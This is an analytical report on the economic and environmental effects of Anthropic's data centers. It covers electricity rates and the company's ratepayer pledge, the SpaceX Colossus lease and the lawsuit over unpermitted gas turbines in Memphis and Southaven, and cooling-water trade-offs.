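Timing also makes the estimate harder. Capacity auctions take place before the year they cover and rely on forecasts, so a data center can raise the price before it opens, or even if it never opens. In the meantime, old plants close and the weather changes. One research team estimated the effect of data centers on local electricity prices at about 5%, but found it harder to determine than the other economic effects it studied, according to the Athens County Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. Utility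 territories usually cover several counties, and the rules for setting rates differ by state and utility.

The effect on market prices may also be larger than the effect on transmission charges. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the full 38.9 GW would raise residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $25 in a month when a household used 1,500 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. In Texas, at least, Anthropic's firmest promise would address less than a third of the increase, and coverage of the rest would depend on the experts' estimate.

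Building new plants would reduce the wholesale part of the increase. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices were lower. Those plants were connected to the grid, though. A campus that never connects could still affect bills through the price of gas, which Anthropic didn't mention in its announcement.

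### Whether data centers have raised bills so far

Economists disagree about whether data centers have raised household electricity bills. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered residential rates by 6%. Data center capacity in the average residential customer's state grew by 160% over that period.

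New demand can lower rates because much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a system costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. If data centers then buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and serving them adds $100 million in costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents ($1.1 billion divided by 12 billion). If serving them adds $300 million instead, the average rises to about 10.8 cents.

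Developers prefer states with cheap power, so a simple comparison between states could understate data centers' effect on electricity prices. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the length of interstate highway that federal planners mapped in each state in 1947. Highways presumably help predict where data centers go because fiber-optic cables often follow them, and a 1947 plan shouldn't directly affect today's electricity prices. The statistical link between the highways and data center growth is rather weak, but a test designed for weak links still rejected a price increase. This approach can't rule out that states with a lot of highway also gained more cheap wind power over the same years.

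Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, used data on individual utilities from 2010 to 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the arrival of data centers raised residential rates by 2.1%. The effect across all customers was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, and it was larger in states that had restructured their electricity markets. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports that a third team, from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40.

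The table converts the three estimates into dollars for a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, at the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Estimate | Change in residential price | Change in a yearly bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watten and colleagues | 6% lower | About $115 less |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2.1% higher | About $40 more |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, per Nordqvist | $1.70 per MWh higher | About $18 more |

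Even the highest of these is much smaller than the increases many households have seen. In July the average residential price was 4.9% higher than a year earlier, which adds about $90 a year for the same home. Data centers were only one of several causes.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Meeks and colleagues found smaller price increases where data centers led to better use of the grid, which is the mechanism Watten and colleagues describe. A utility with spare capacity in its power plants and lines can serve a data center cheaply, while one without it has to build more.

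The past may therefore be a poor guide to future bills. *AI for AI* (2026) reviews several studies that found lower rates where demand grew, but cautions that those studies cover years of modest growth and underused capacity. Watten and colleagues likewise warned that supply constraints could reverse their result. Anthropic told investors that demand for electricity was already growing faster than supply. If that's correct, data centers are more likely to raise bills over the next few years than they were over the last ten. The consulting firm ICF forecast that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030 (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

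Anthropic hasn't said whether it would subtract any savings from lower rates when calculating what it owes under the pledge. If a data center raised wholesale prices by $40 million but saved other customers $50 million by sharing the grid's fixed costs, Anthropic could argue that it owed nothing. It also isn't clear whether "consumers" includes factories, whose prices rose more in the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate.

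### Special tariffs for large users

Many utilities and their regulators now use large-user tariffs instead of relying on voluntary promises. These tariffs set separate rates and contract terms for customers above a certain size. Their main purpose is to stop a data center from reserving a large amount of power, using only part of it, and leaving other customers to pay for the unused equipment.

Ohio's utility commission approved an influential example in July 2025. New data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. A data center that reserved 500 MW and used 300 MW would pay for 425 MW. The data centers must also show that they can afford the commitment and pay an exit fee if they cancel. Virginia's regulators approved similar terms for Dominion Energy in November 2025. From January 2027,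 Dominion's largest new customers must sign up for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the network capacity and 60% of the generation they contract for.

These tariffs fill a gap left by Anthropic's monthly payments because they require customers who leave early to pay what they still owe. They are also enforceable, because a utility commission can inspect the accounts and order a company to pay, whereas a household probably couldn't sue Anthropic over a promise on its website. In states with strict tariffs, the pledge adds less protection for consumers and costs Anthropic less, since the company would have to pay many of the same charges anyway.

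A tariff has much less effect on market prices. Ohio can decide who pays for a substation in Columbus, but the PJM auction sets the capacity price for customers in a dozen other states as well. For those customers, Anthropic's promise to cover price effects could matter more, if the company can find a workable way to calculate them.

### Cutting power use at the peak

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data center that draws less power from the grid in those hours may avoid the need for a new power plant or line, even if it runs at full power the rest of the time. It can do this by pausing training runs, moving customers' requests to another region, or switching to batteries and backup generators.

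Anthropic has a financial reason to do so, but not an overwhelming one. At $270 per MW-day, reserve capacity for one gigawatt costs about $99 million a year. If Anthropic could avoid that charge by shutting the whole site down for 50 hours, it would lose about $75 million of revenue at the rough rate used earlier. Pausing only the training runs would cost less, since they don't earn money directly. A company as short of computing capacity as Anthropic might still prefer to run diesel generators, which would avoid raising the neighbors' electricity bills but pollute their air.

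In Texas, a data center that cuts its power use at peak times can lower the grid's costs but also shift transmission costs to other customers. The state has traditionally divided transmission costs according to each user's demand at the highest point of each month from June to September. A data center that shuts down at those four moments can avoid much of the charge, so other customers pay more for existing lines. When Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the cost sharing altogether, the increase for residents rose from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. In 2025 the Texas legislature told regulators to review the method, which applies until they change it.

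### Similar pledges and progress since February

Microsoft made a similar promise before Anthropic did, saying in January that it would pay utility rates high enough to cover its power costs and would work with utilities to expand supply. In March seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which has a similar aim.

In July President Trump extended that pledge to utilities, data center developers and governors. *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* (Moon, 2026) reports that it is non-binding, and Trump had described it as "PR help". By October more than 300 organizations had joined, and the signatories supplied about 80% of the electricity that American homes and businesses use. The utilities' participation matters because any protection would reach households through the rates and bills that utilities prepare. But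 Boak reported that the original pledge had done little to reassure voters.

Anthropic's progress is difficult to judge. The clearest related step is its acceptance of Governor Abbott's guidelines in Texas. It doesn't appear to have announced a payment to consumers, a utility agreement to carry out the pledge, or an estimate of its effect on prices at any site. It also seems not to have published a formula, a spending cap or the name of an independent auditor. EconoTimes said that neither Anthropic nor Microsoft had provided before-and-after figures for household bills.

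This is partly because many of the dedicated data centers haven't opened and may not have raised anyone's bill yet. But the first Anthropic Direct site began operating in 2026, so the company could already publish its method and apply it there.

For shareholders, the pledge is an open-ended cost, like the uncapped fuel charges. Mercer and Ward both discussed it as a public promise alongside the S-1, and neither reported how much Anthropic expects to spend on it. Anthropic has more control over this cost than over the price of gas, because it helps choose the experts and can decide how generously to interpret the pledge. A narrow interpretation would save money but could antagonize the commissions and county boards whose approval Anthropic needs.

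As more companies make pledges, it also becomes more important that they use the same method. If each company hires its own experts and assumes that its data center was the first to arrive, five companies in the hypothetical market would pay a total of about $91 million toward a $183 million increase. Consumers would still pay the other half, even though each company could say it had kept its promise.

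## The Colossus lease and the dispute over gas turbines in Memphis

Anthropic's electricity pledge addresses its neighbors' bills, but in the Memphis area, where Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, neighbors mostly complain about exhaust and noise. SpaceX gained two data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, when it acquired the AI company xAI early in 2026. xAI had brought in dozens of gas turbines without air permits to power the data centers, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over the turbines that serve Colossus 2.

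### What Anthropic rents

Anthropic announced the deal in early May 2026. According to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei saying that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

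At first, xAI seemed likely to keep Colossus 2 for itself. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic had booked capacity at both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The payments total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The agreement covers about 325,000 chips, according to Gaffney's Scientific American article *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. If Colossus 1 supplies 220,000 of them, about a third are in Colossus 2.

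That third weakens what would have been Anthropic's best defense, which is that Colossus 1 has had an air permit since 2025 and the lawsuit concerns the power plant for Colossus 2.

Anthropic agreed to a high price to get capacity quickly. If the chips in Colossus 2 draw as much power as those in Colossus 1, or somewhat more, the deal covers roughly 450 to 500 MW. Anthropic would then be paying at least $30 million a year per megawatt. By comparison, Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt.

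The $1.25 billion figure is also out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements in Anthropic's October filing, which together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination starting in January 2027 for the first agreement and March for the second, so they could end as early as April and May, respectively. It's unclear how much of the added capacity is in Colossus 2.

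### Turbines in two states

xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 in a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis, a few miles from Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. The local utility couldn't supply enough power, so xAI parked gas turbines there on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the NAACP, alleges that xAI ran at least 35 turbines at the site without permits.

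In July 2025 xAI got a permit for 15 turbines, on the condition that it fit them with selective catalytic reduction equipment, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable*. The equipment injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Community groups appealed the permit. An SELC attorney told Gaffney that the temporary turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 around the time similar machines began appearing in Mississippi.

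Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines there would not need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. xAI began installing them in August.

In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines. State regulators counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, when the plant's capacity reached about 1,775 MW. The newest turbines can stay until July 2027 under a negotiated timetable. Each turbine is supposed to stay for no more than a year, but by July 2027 Southaven will have had "temporary" turbines for almost two years.

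Mississippi also approved 41 permanent turbines for the site in March 2026, and environmental groups are challenging that permit. People across the state line, some of whom live within five miles of the plant, have no formal say in Mississippi's permitting, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

In January the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that temporary turbines needed permits if their emissions exceeded the usual thresholds, but by July it was considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units.

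Southaven's mayor estimated that the project could bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Gaffney that xAI had followed the state's rule on temporary equipment: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

### The lawsuit

The main question in the NAACP's lawsuit is whether Jerome is right. The group sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, alleging that they built a power plant without the permits the federal Clean Air Act requires. On May 6, the same week Anthropic announced its deal, the NAACP asked the court to halt the unpermitted pollution while the case continued.

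In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the suit threatened national security. A Pentagon official said the military relied on Grok, xAI's model, and had used it in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the suit but could not end it over the NAACP's objection (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department responded by filing a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

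On October 30 the judge also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She rejected its arguments that its turbines were exempt as mobile sources, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). xAI had also relied on the state's assurance. The judge accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view but held that this view did not bind the court, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

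The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. But without the mobile-source exemption, xAI has lost much of its defense and must show another reason why the plant needed no permit. SpaceX did not comment publicly on the October 30 ruling.

Residents have separately sued xAI and SpaceX over noise. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

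### Who would pay

Anthropic is not a defendant in the NAACP's suit. The Clean Air Act makes a plant's owner or operator responsible for its permits, and Anthropic is neither. SpaceX runs the data centers and Anthropic uses the computers under contracts that people call a lease but SpaceX described as "Cloud Services Agreements". A court would probably need evidence that Anthropic controlled the turbines to hold it liable, and nobody has publicly alleged that it did.

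The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, slightly more than Anthropic pays SpaceX in a day under the original agreement. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly one month of Anthropic's payments. Courts often impose less than the maximum and consider good faith, so the state's assurance could still help xAI when the court sets a penalty.

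For an operator with a customer like Anthropic, even a large fine might cost less than waiting for permits, which probably explains much of xAI's hurry. Critics also have a reason to blame Anthropic, because its payments make the hurry worthwhile.

An order to shut down the turbines would hurt Anthropic more than a fine would. The company could lose its share of Colossus 2 at short notice and have to look for a replacement in the same expensive short-term market. Colossus 1 would keep running, because the suit covers only the Southaven plant.

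### The pollutants

A gas turbine burns fuel at such high temperatures that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). These gases irritate the lungs and react with other pollutants in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. They also help form fine particles (PM2.5), which are at most 2.5 micrometers across and can reach deep into the lungs. Long-term exposure to these particles raises the risk of heart and lung disease. Turbines also emit some fine particles directly, along with carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

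The published figures for Southaven are estimates of what the turbines could emit.

| Estimate | Turbines covered | NOx, tons a year | Tons per turbine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAACP complaint, April | 27 | About 1,700 | 63 |
| NAACP motion, May | 33 | 2,508 | 76 |
| Reuters, July, per The Next Web | 30 | About 2,500 | 83 |

Federal permitting begins at 100 tons a year, so even two turbines would need a permit under any of these estimates. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a more recent allegation of over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which is plausible given that the fleet had more than doubled.

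Reuters based its estimate on manufacturers' specifications and assumed that each turbine would run all year at 80% of its capacity. Actual emissions could be well below the estimate if xAI keeps some of the turbines as spares. A University of Wisconsin researcher told Reuters that a plant with the estimated emissions would rank among the 25 US gas plants that emit the most NOx. But that ranking compares Southaven's potential emissions with other plants' actual emissions, so it may overstate Southaven's position.

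### What air measurements show

The effect on people nearby also depends on the wind, other weather conditions and how high the exhaust rises. Air measurements could settle some of this, but the available ones are limited.

The American Lung Association gave an F for ozone to both Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. The grades cover 2022 to 2024, so they mostly predate Colossus 1 and entirely predate the Southaven turbines. The area therefore already had too much ozone before xAI added more NOx, but the grades can't be used to measure how much worse xAI has made it.

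In June 2025 a contractor tested the air for the city of Memphis on two days and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. It didn't measure ozone, which was the main concern, and two days of tests can't show what the air is like over a year. University of Tennessee researchers analyzed satellite data for Time magazine and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around Colossus 1 were 79% higher than before it opened. Satellites measure the gas through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so this is only a rough guide to what people breathe at ground level. Both results are from before the Southaven plant started up.

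Gaffney described fine-particle monitors at some residents' homes. These can show when the air is bad, but they can't distinguish turbine exhaust from traffic fumes, wildfire smoke or smoke from a neighbor's grill. They also don't measure NOx, the pollutant at the center of the lawsuit. A health study cited in Oil & Gas Watch's *Wave of gas plants for data centers threatens communities* projected that the turbines would expose residents to more soot, but this is an estimate rather than measured exposure.

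Asthma is more common than the county average in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the Southaven turbines, according to Reuters' analysis. About 94% of residents in the Tennessee part of that area are Black, compared with 52% in Shelby County as a whole. The turbines are too new to have caused most of the asthma, but people nearby appear more vulnerable than average to extra pollution. Given these figures, the residents' complaint about unfairness is easy to understand.

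A proper test of the plant's effect on air quality would need monitors for NOx, ozone and particles both upwind and downwind, with records of which turbines were running at the time. Without such a test, neither residents nor SpaceX can prove how much harm the plant has done.

### The criticism of Anthropic

Critics objected to Anthropic's deal almost immediately. Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, called it "a really bad look", though he acknowledged that Anthropic was severely short of compute. In *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, the climate analyst Joshi (2026) argued that the company's good reputation among progressives was undeserved, and that panic and impatience caused the worst effects of data center growth.

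The attacks resumed around the stock listing. On November 9 the campaign group Climate Power claimed in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) that Anthropic now had a larger air pollution footprint than xAI, citing the reported $3.4 billion generator purchase and the payments to SpaceX. The claim seems to rest largely on gas plants that aren't running yet, so it is a poor guide to who pollutes more today. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the environmental news site Grist published Yoder's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (2026), which asked why the company's safety mission left out its own effect on the climate.

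The Memphis deal doesn't seem to have broken any specific promise by Anthropic. The company's firm commitments on electricity prices don't cover capacity it leases in existing data centers, and turbines beside a data center add little to anyone's electricity bill. Anthropic repeated the electricity pledge when it announced the deal but did not mention the turbines. It also wrote that it was "very intentional" about where it added capacity, but the criteria it gave were democratic government, suitable laws and a secure supply chain. It doesn't appear to have promised anything about air pollution.

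The criticism is stronger given Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. The Southaven plant's neighbors could fairly ask how the company weighed their interests before signing the lease. Anthropic could answer that the turbines were already running before it signed and that xAI would have used the capacity itself. That answer is less convincing now that the number of turbines has risen from 46 to 69 since May, although much of the demand comes from xAI's own work and other customers.

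Anthropic's only reported response came in August, when a spokesperson said it was engaging with residents and city officials. It has not said whether it asked SpaceX to get permits or install pollution controls. Anthropic would have had some influence because it is SpaceX's largest customer, according to Bloomberg. It will have more from January, when it can first give notice on the lease.

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its brand already attracted heightened scrutiny over environmental and health effects. Criticism over Memphis had begun more than five months earlier, so this was accurate, and a warning that such scrutiny "could" arise would have been misleading.

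### Whether anyone acted on the controversy

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has lost a significant customer over the turbines. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion exceeded its revenue for the first half of the year, which was about $16.2 billion based on its compute costs. Some individuals may have canceled over Memphis without anyone noticing. But Colossus let Anthropic raise its usage limits, and customers who had complained about those limits probably cared more about the increase than about where the computers were.

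The gas turbines in Memphis do not seem to have prompted a consumer campaign against Claude comparable to #QuitGPT, which urged people earlier in 2026 to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. There have also been no reports of Anthropic employees resigning or petitioning over the turbines.

Judge Brown let the lawsuit proceed less than three weeks before Anthropic set its share price, and Climate Power published its attack nine days before, so investors had plenty of warning. Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it had first proposed. Some funds may have stayed away because of the turbines, but not enough to hold down the price.

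Local officials may be the most likely to act. In August, weeks after Musk announced another data center for Memphis, the city council backed a temporary halt to new ones in a first vote, Gaffney reported. A halt could limit how much computing capacity SpaceX can rent to Anthropic later. KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, has spent months traveling through Tennessee, Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas to build a regional coalition against data center pollution. If he or his allies reach Texas or Kentucky, where landlords are building campuses for Anthropic, they can tell county officials that the company rented computers in Memphis while the turbines there had no permits.

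## Cooling water and SpaceX's warning to its investors

SpaceX, Anthropic's landlord in Memphis, needs water as well as power to run its data centers. The Wired article *Data Center Operators Are Trying to Fix Their Water Use Problems* reports that SpaceX amended its registration statement in June 2026, just before its own stock listing, to warn that water scarcity, drought and water regulation could hold back data center development.

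### Two companies' wording

In a risk-factor heading in its *S-1/A* (an amended S-1), SpaceX lists water, between power and AI processors, among the things its AI business depends on. SpaceX told investors that its ability to add data centers was already "increasingly constrained" by the availability of affordable power and water. It warned that drought, competition for local supplies or new rules could leave it without enough water for cooling, raise its costs, delay its expansion, or force it to use other cooling equipment that costs more or is harder to get.

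Anthropic discloses much less about water, at least in the passage that Raimonde quoted, which lists water use as one of several subjects of public controversy. Anthropic's concern there is local opposition, whereas SpaceX warned about running short of water. This is probably because SpaceX builds and operates its own data centers, while Anthropic mostly leaves that to the companies it rents them from.

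SpaceX's lawyers also seem to have had cases like *In re Alphabet* in mind. The risk factors open with a notice that mentions of past events are only examples and do not represent "whether or not such factors have or have not occurred in the past". A general notice like that might not protect a company whose specific warning misled people, but SpaceX needs it less on water because it said outright that the constraint existed.

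### How a landlord's shortage reaches its tenant

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. When the cooling can't keep up, chips slow down to prevent damage and eventually shut off, so an operator short of cooling has to run fewer of them. The tenant then gets less computing, even if the power supply and the chips are working properly.

SpaceX also rents some computing from other companies. It warned that relying on these providers exposes it to "cooling capacity constraints" beyond its control, and that it must pay for some of the rented capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic is in the same position on a much larger scale. Its capacity sits on other companies' balance sheets, as Global Data Center Hub put it, and in most cases those companies also hold the wells, water contracts and cooling towers.

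If a water restriction forced a 500 MW site to run 10% fewer chips for a month, Anthropic would lose about $55 million of revenue, based on the earlier rough figure of $1.1 billion of monthly revenue per gigawatt. Its contract would determine whether it got a discount on the rent. If the landlord shared the site with its tenant, as SpaceX does at Colossus 2, it would also have to decide whose work to slow down.

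Water can also delay a site before it opens, if the developer has to redesign the cooling system and order different equipment.

(SpaceX also plans data centers in orbit, which would radiate their heat into space and need no cooling water. It told investors that nobody had yet tried to operate one.)

### Evaporative cooling and closed loops

In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat from the servers, and pumps carry it to a cooling tower outside. Some of the water evaporates there, which cools the rest before it returns to the servers. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water to a sewer and replaces it to keep scale from clogging the pipes.

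The drained water is why withdrawal differs from consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, well or utility, and consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. According to the US Geological Survey, American power plants withdrew 133 billion gallons a day in 2015 but consumed only about 4 billion, because many of them pass river water through once and return it warmer. Cooling towers withdraw much less water than these once-through systems but consume most of it.

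In a closed loop, the same water or coolant circulates through sealed pipes. Fans can remove its heat in cool weather, but in hot weather the operator runs chillers, which are industrial refrigeration machines. After the first fill, the loop needs only small top-ups.

The term "closed loop" can mislead, though, because it may describe only the pipes that run past the servers. If those pipes pass their heat to a second circuit with a cooling tower, the site still evaporates a lot of water. A county official told that a proposed data center has a closed loop should ask how the heat leaves the building.

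### A worked example

Engineers measure a site's water use in liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computers. A common figure for evaporative cooling is 1.8 liters. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat, and the pumps, fans and power equipment add heat of their own, so the 1.8-liter figure describes a site that removes nearly all its heat by evaporation. Many sites evaporate water only in warm weather and have a much lower annual average.

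For a facility with 100 MW of computers running all day:

100,000 kW × 24 hours = 2.4 million kWh

2.4 million kWh × 1.8 liters ≈ 4.3 million liters, or 1.1 million gallons, a day

That is roughly what 3,800 American households use, at 300 gallons each. If the operator drained a fifth of the water it took in, it would withdraw about 1.4 million gallons, consume 1.1 million and return 0.3 million to the sewer.

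Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, which uses evaporative cooling, consumed more than 1 billion gallons of water in 2024, according to the Wired article. That averages about 2.7 million gallons a day, the amount that 240 MW of computers would need in this example.

A closed loop with chillers would cut the 1.1 million gallons almost to zero, but it would use more electricity. Suppose that on a hot day the pumps and fans for evaporative cooling draw 5 MW, while the chillers and their fans draw 20 MW. The table adds the water that a gas plant might consume to supply the electricity, based on about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour for an efficient combined-cycle plant with cooling towers.

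| Hot day at a 100 MW facility | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop with chillers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power for computers and cooling | 105 MW | 120 MW |
| Water consumed on site | 1.1 million gallons | Close to zero |
| Water consumed at the gas plant | 0.5 million gallons | 0.6 million gallons |
| Total water consumed | 1.6 million gallons | 0.6 million gallons |

The extra 15 MW is a 14% increase in the site's power draw. The average increase over a year would be smaller, because the chillers don't have to run in cool weather. But the power supply has to cover the hottest day, so a site with a fixed supply might have to leave out 15 MW of chips, which would cost Anthropic about $16 million of revenue a month.

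The water is cheap. At $5 per thousand gallons, a typical price for a large customer, the site would pay less than $6,000 a day for water while earning about $3.7 million a day. The chillers' extra electricity would cost over $20,000 a day at $60 per megawatt-hour. Even a tenfold rise in the price of water would hardly affect Anthropic's finances. The danger for an AI company is that a utility won't supply the water at any price, or will supply it only after several years of construction.

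### Water used at power plants

Most of the water data centers consume may be lost at power plants miles away. Coal, nuclear and many gas plants use steam to drive turbines, then have to cool it, and cooling towers do this by evaporating water. A nuclear plant with cooling towers loses roughly 670 gallons per megawatt-hour, so powering the 100 MW facility from one would consume more water than the facility's own evaporative cooling.

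Meta is one of the few developers that publish this indirect consumption. *AI's Water Strain Includes Surging Demand From Electricity Use* (Woody and Chediak, 2026) reports from the company's figures that Meta consumed 21 billion gallons in 2024, up nearly 120% from 2021. About 96% of that was indirect, and about 0.8 billion gallons went to Meta's own sites. The article also cites an estimate by University of Michigan researchers that offsite water would add 14 billion gallons a year to the consumption of three large AI data centers planned in Michigan.

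Such estimates depend on which power plants the researchers assume and whether they count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost no water.

Woody and Chediak correctly point out that efforts to cut cooling water leave most of the industry's consumption untouched, and that the efficient systems also need electricity. In the example, the chillers still reduce total water consumption by nearly two-thirds. Generating their extra electricity consumes about 70,000 gallons at the gas plant, but the chillers save more than a million at the site.

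Anthropic's on-site plants in Texas should need relatively little water, because most of the capacity will probably be simple-cycle turbines and engines, which have no steam to cool. These machines save water but burn more gas, and the developers may have chosen them for speed rather than to save water.

### National totals and peak days

Data centers directly use far less water than farms. The Wired article cites a 2024 projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, could consume up to 33 billion gallons a year by 2030 if they relied heavily on evaporative cooling. The article describes this as on par with or less than water-intensive industries such as agriculture, which greatly understates the gap with agriculture. Irrigation consumed about 73 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the U.S. Geological Survey. At that rate, it would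 consume the data centers' projected annual total in about eleven hours. The gap with oil and gas is smaller. A fracked well can use 1.5 to 16 million gallons, so 33 billion gallons would supply about 2,000 to 22,000 wells.

Water from California farms isn't available to a data center in Texas, however, and a town's pipes and treatment plants can deliver only a limited amount each day. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, who studies data center water use, called water "a highly local, highly regional issue". Data centers need the most cooling in summer, when households are also watering their lawns.

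Suppose a town can treat 10 million gallons of water a day and uses 9.2 million on its hottest days, leaving 800,000 to spare. If the 100 MW facility evaporated water on only 90 days of the year, it would need 1.1 million gallons on a hot day, 300,000 more than the town could spare, even though its annual average would be only about 280,000 gallons a day.

The developer could pay for the town to expand its treatment works. Storage tanks would help during a short heat wave. Treated wastewater is often better still because the data center then doesn't compete for drinking water, though the town may have already committed the wastewater to a golf course or a river downstream. In Memphis, xAI promised a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, which would spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water.

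National totals are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI is draining the country's water, but they are of little use to a utility manager who has to meet local demand in August. Local supply matters more to Anthropic's investors because a single utility's refusal can delay a campus.

Some of the critics' numbers are weak too. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* warns that a single data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. The figure comes from a 2022 web page by Sensorex, which makes water sensors. At 100 gallons a person, such a city would use 5 million gallons a day. In the worked example, a data center would need about 440 MW of computers, cooled entirely by evaporation, to use that much. Very few data centers were that big in 2022. Several of the campuses now under construction are bigger, but many of them won't use evaporative cooling.

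The institute has a stronger case when it argues that projections usually leave out the water used for construction and energy. It also objects to companies calling a project "water positive", meaning they pay to restore more water than they consume. The location of the restored water matters more than the number of gallons, because restoring a wetland in another river basin doesn't help the aquifer under the data center, though a project in the same basin might.

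### The choice between water and power

Technology companies disagree about which cooling method is better. Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have indicated that they are moving away from evaporative cooling entirely, including at an expansion of the Stargate project in a water-stressed part of Texas. Google wants to keep using it where water is plentiful. Ben Townsend, its head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Wired that "a one-size-fits-all strategy just doesn't work", and the company defended evaporative cooling in an April filing to the European Union.

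Google's position is self-interested, because evaporative cooling saves it money, but research by Ren's team supports it. The team found that if all US data centers used some evaporative cooling when electricity demand peaked, they could free up 10 to 30 GW of power. The low end of that range is twice Anthropic's planned capacity for 2026. In a wet region with a strained grid, a data center that refuses to use water may not be helping its neighbors.

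Public opinion, however, gives developers a reason to avoid evaporative cooling. Water scarcity was the top resource concern in Gallup's poll on local data centers. A developer facing a hostile hearing will find it easier to promise not to evaporate water than to explain the trade-off.

A dispute over water can increase demand for power, as in Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025 the city council refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center that had planned to use city water. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with an air-cooled design, which will need more electricity on the hottest afternoons, when Arizona has the least to spare.

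### Anthropic's promise

In its February announcement on electricity prices, Anthropic also promised to address environmental impacts, "including deploying water-efficient cooling technologies". Like the pledge on electricity prices, this promise applies directly only to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners, so it wouldn't cover Colossus.

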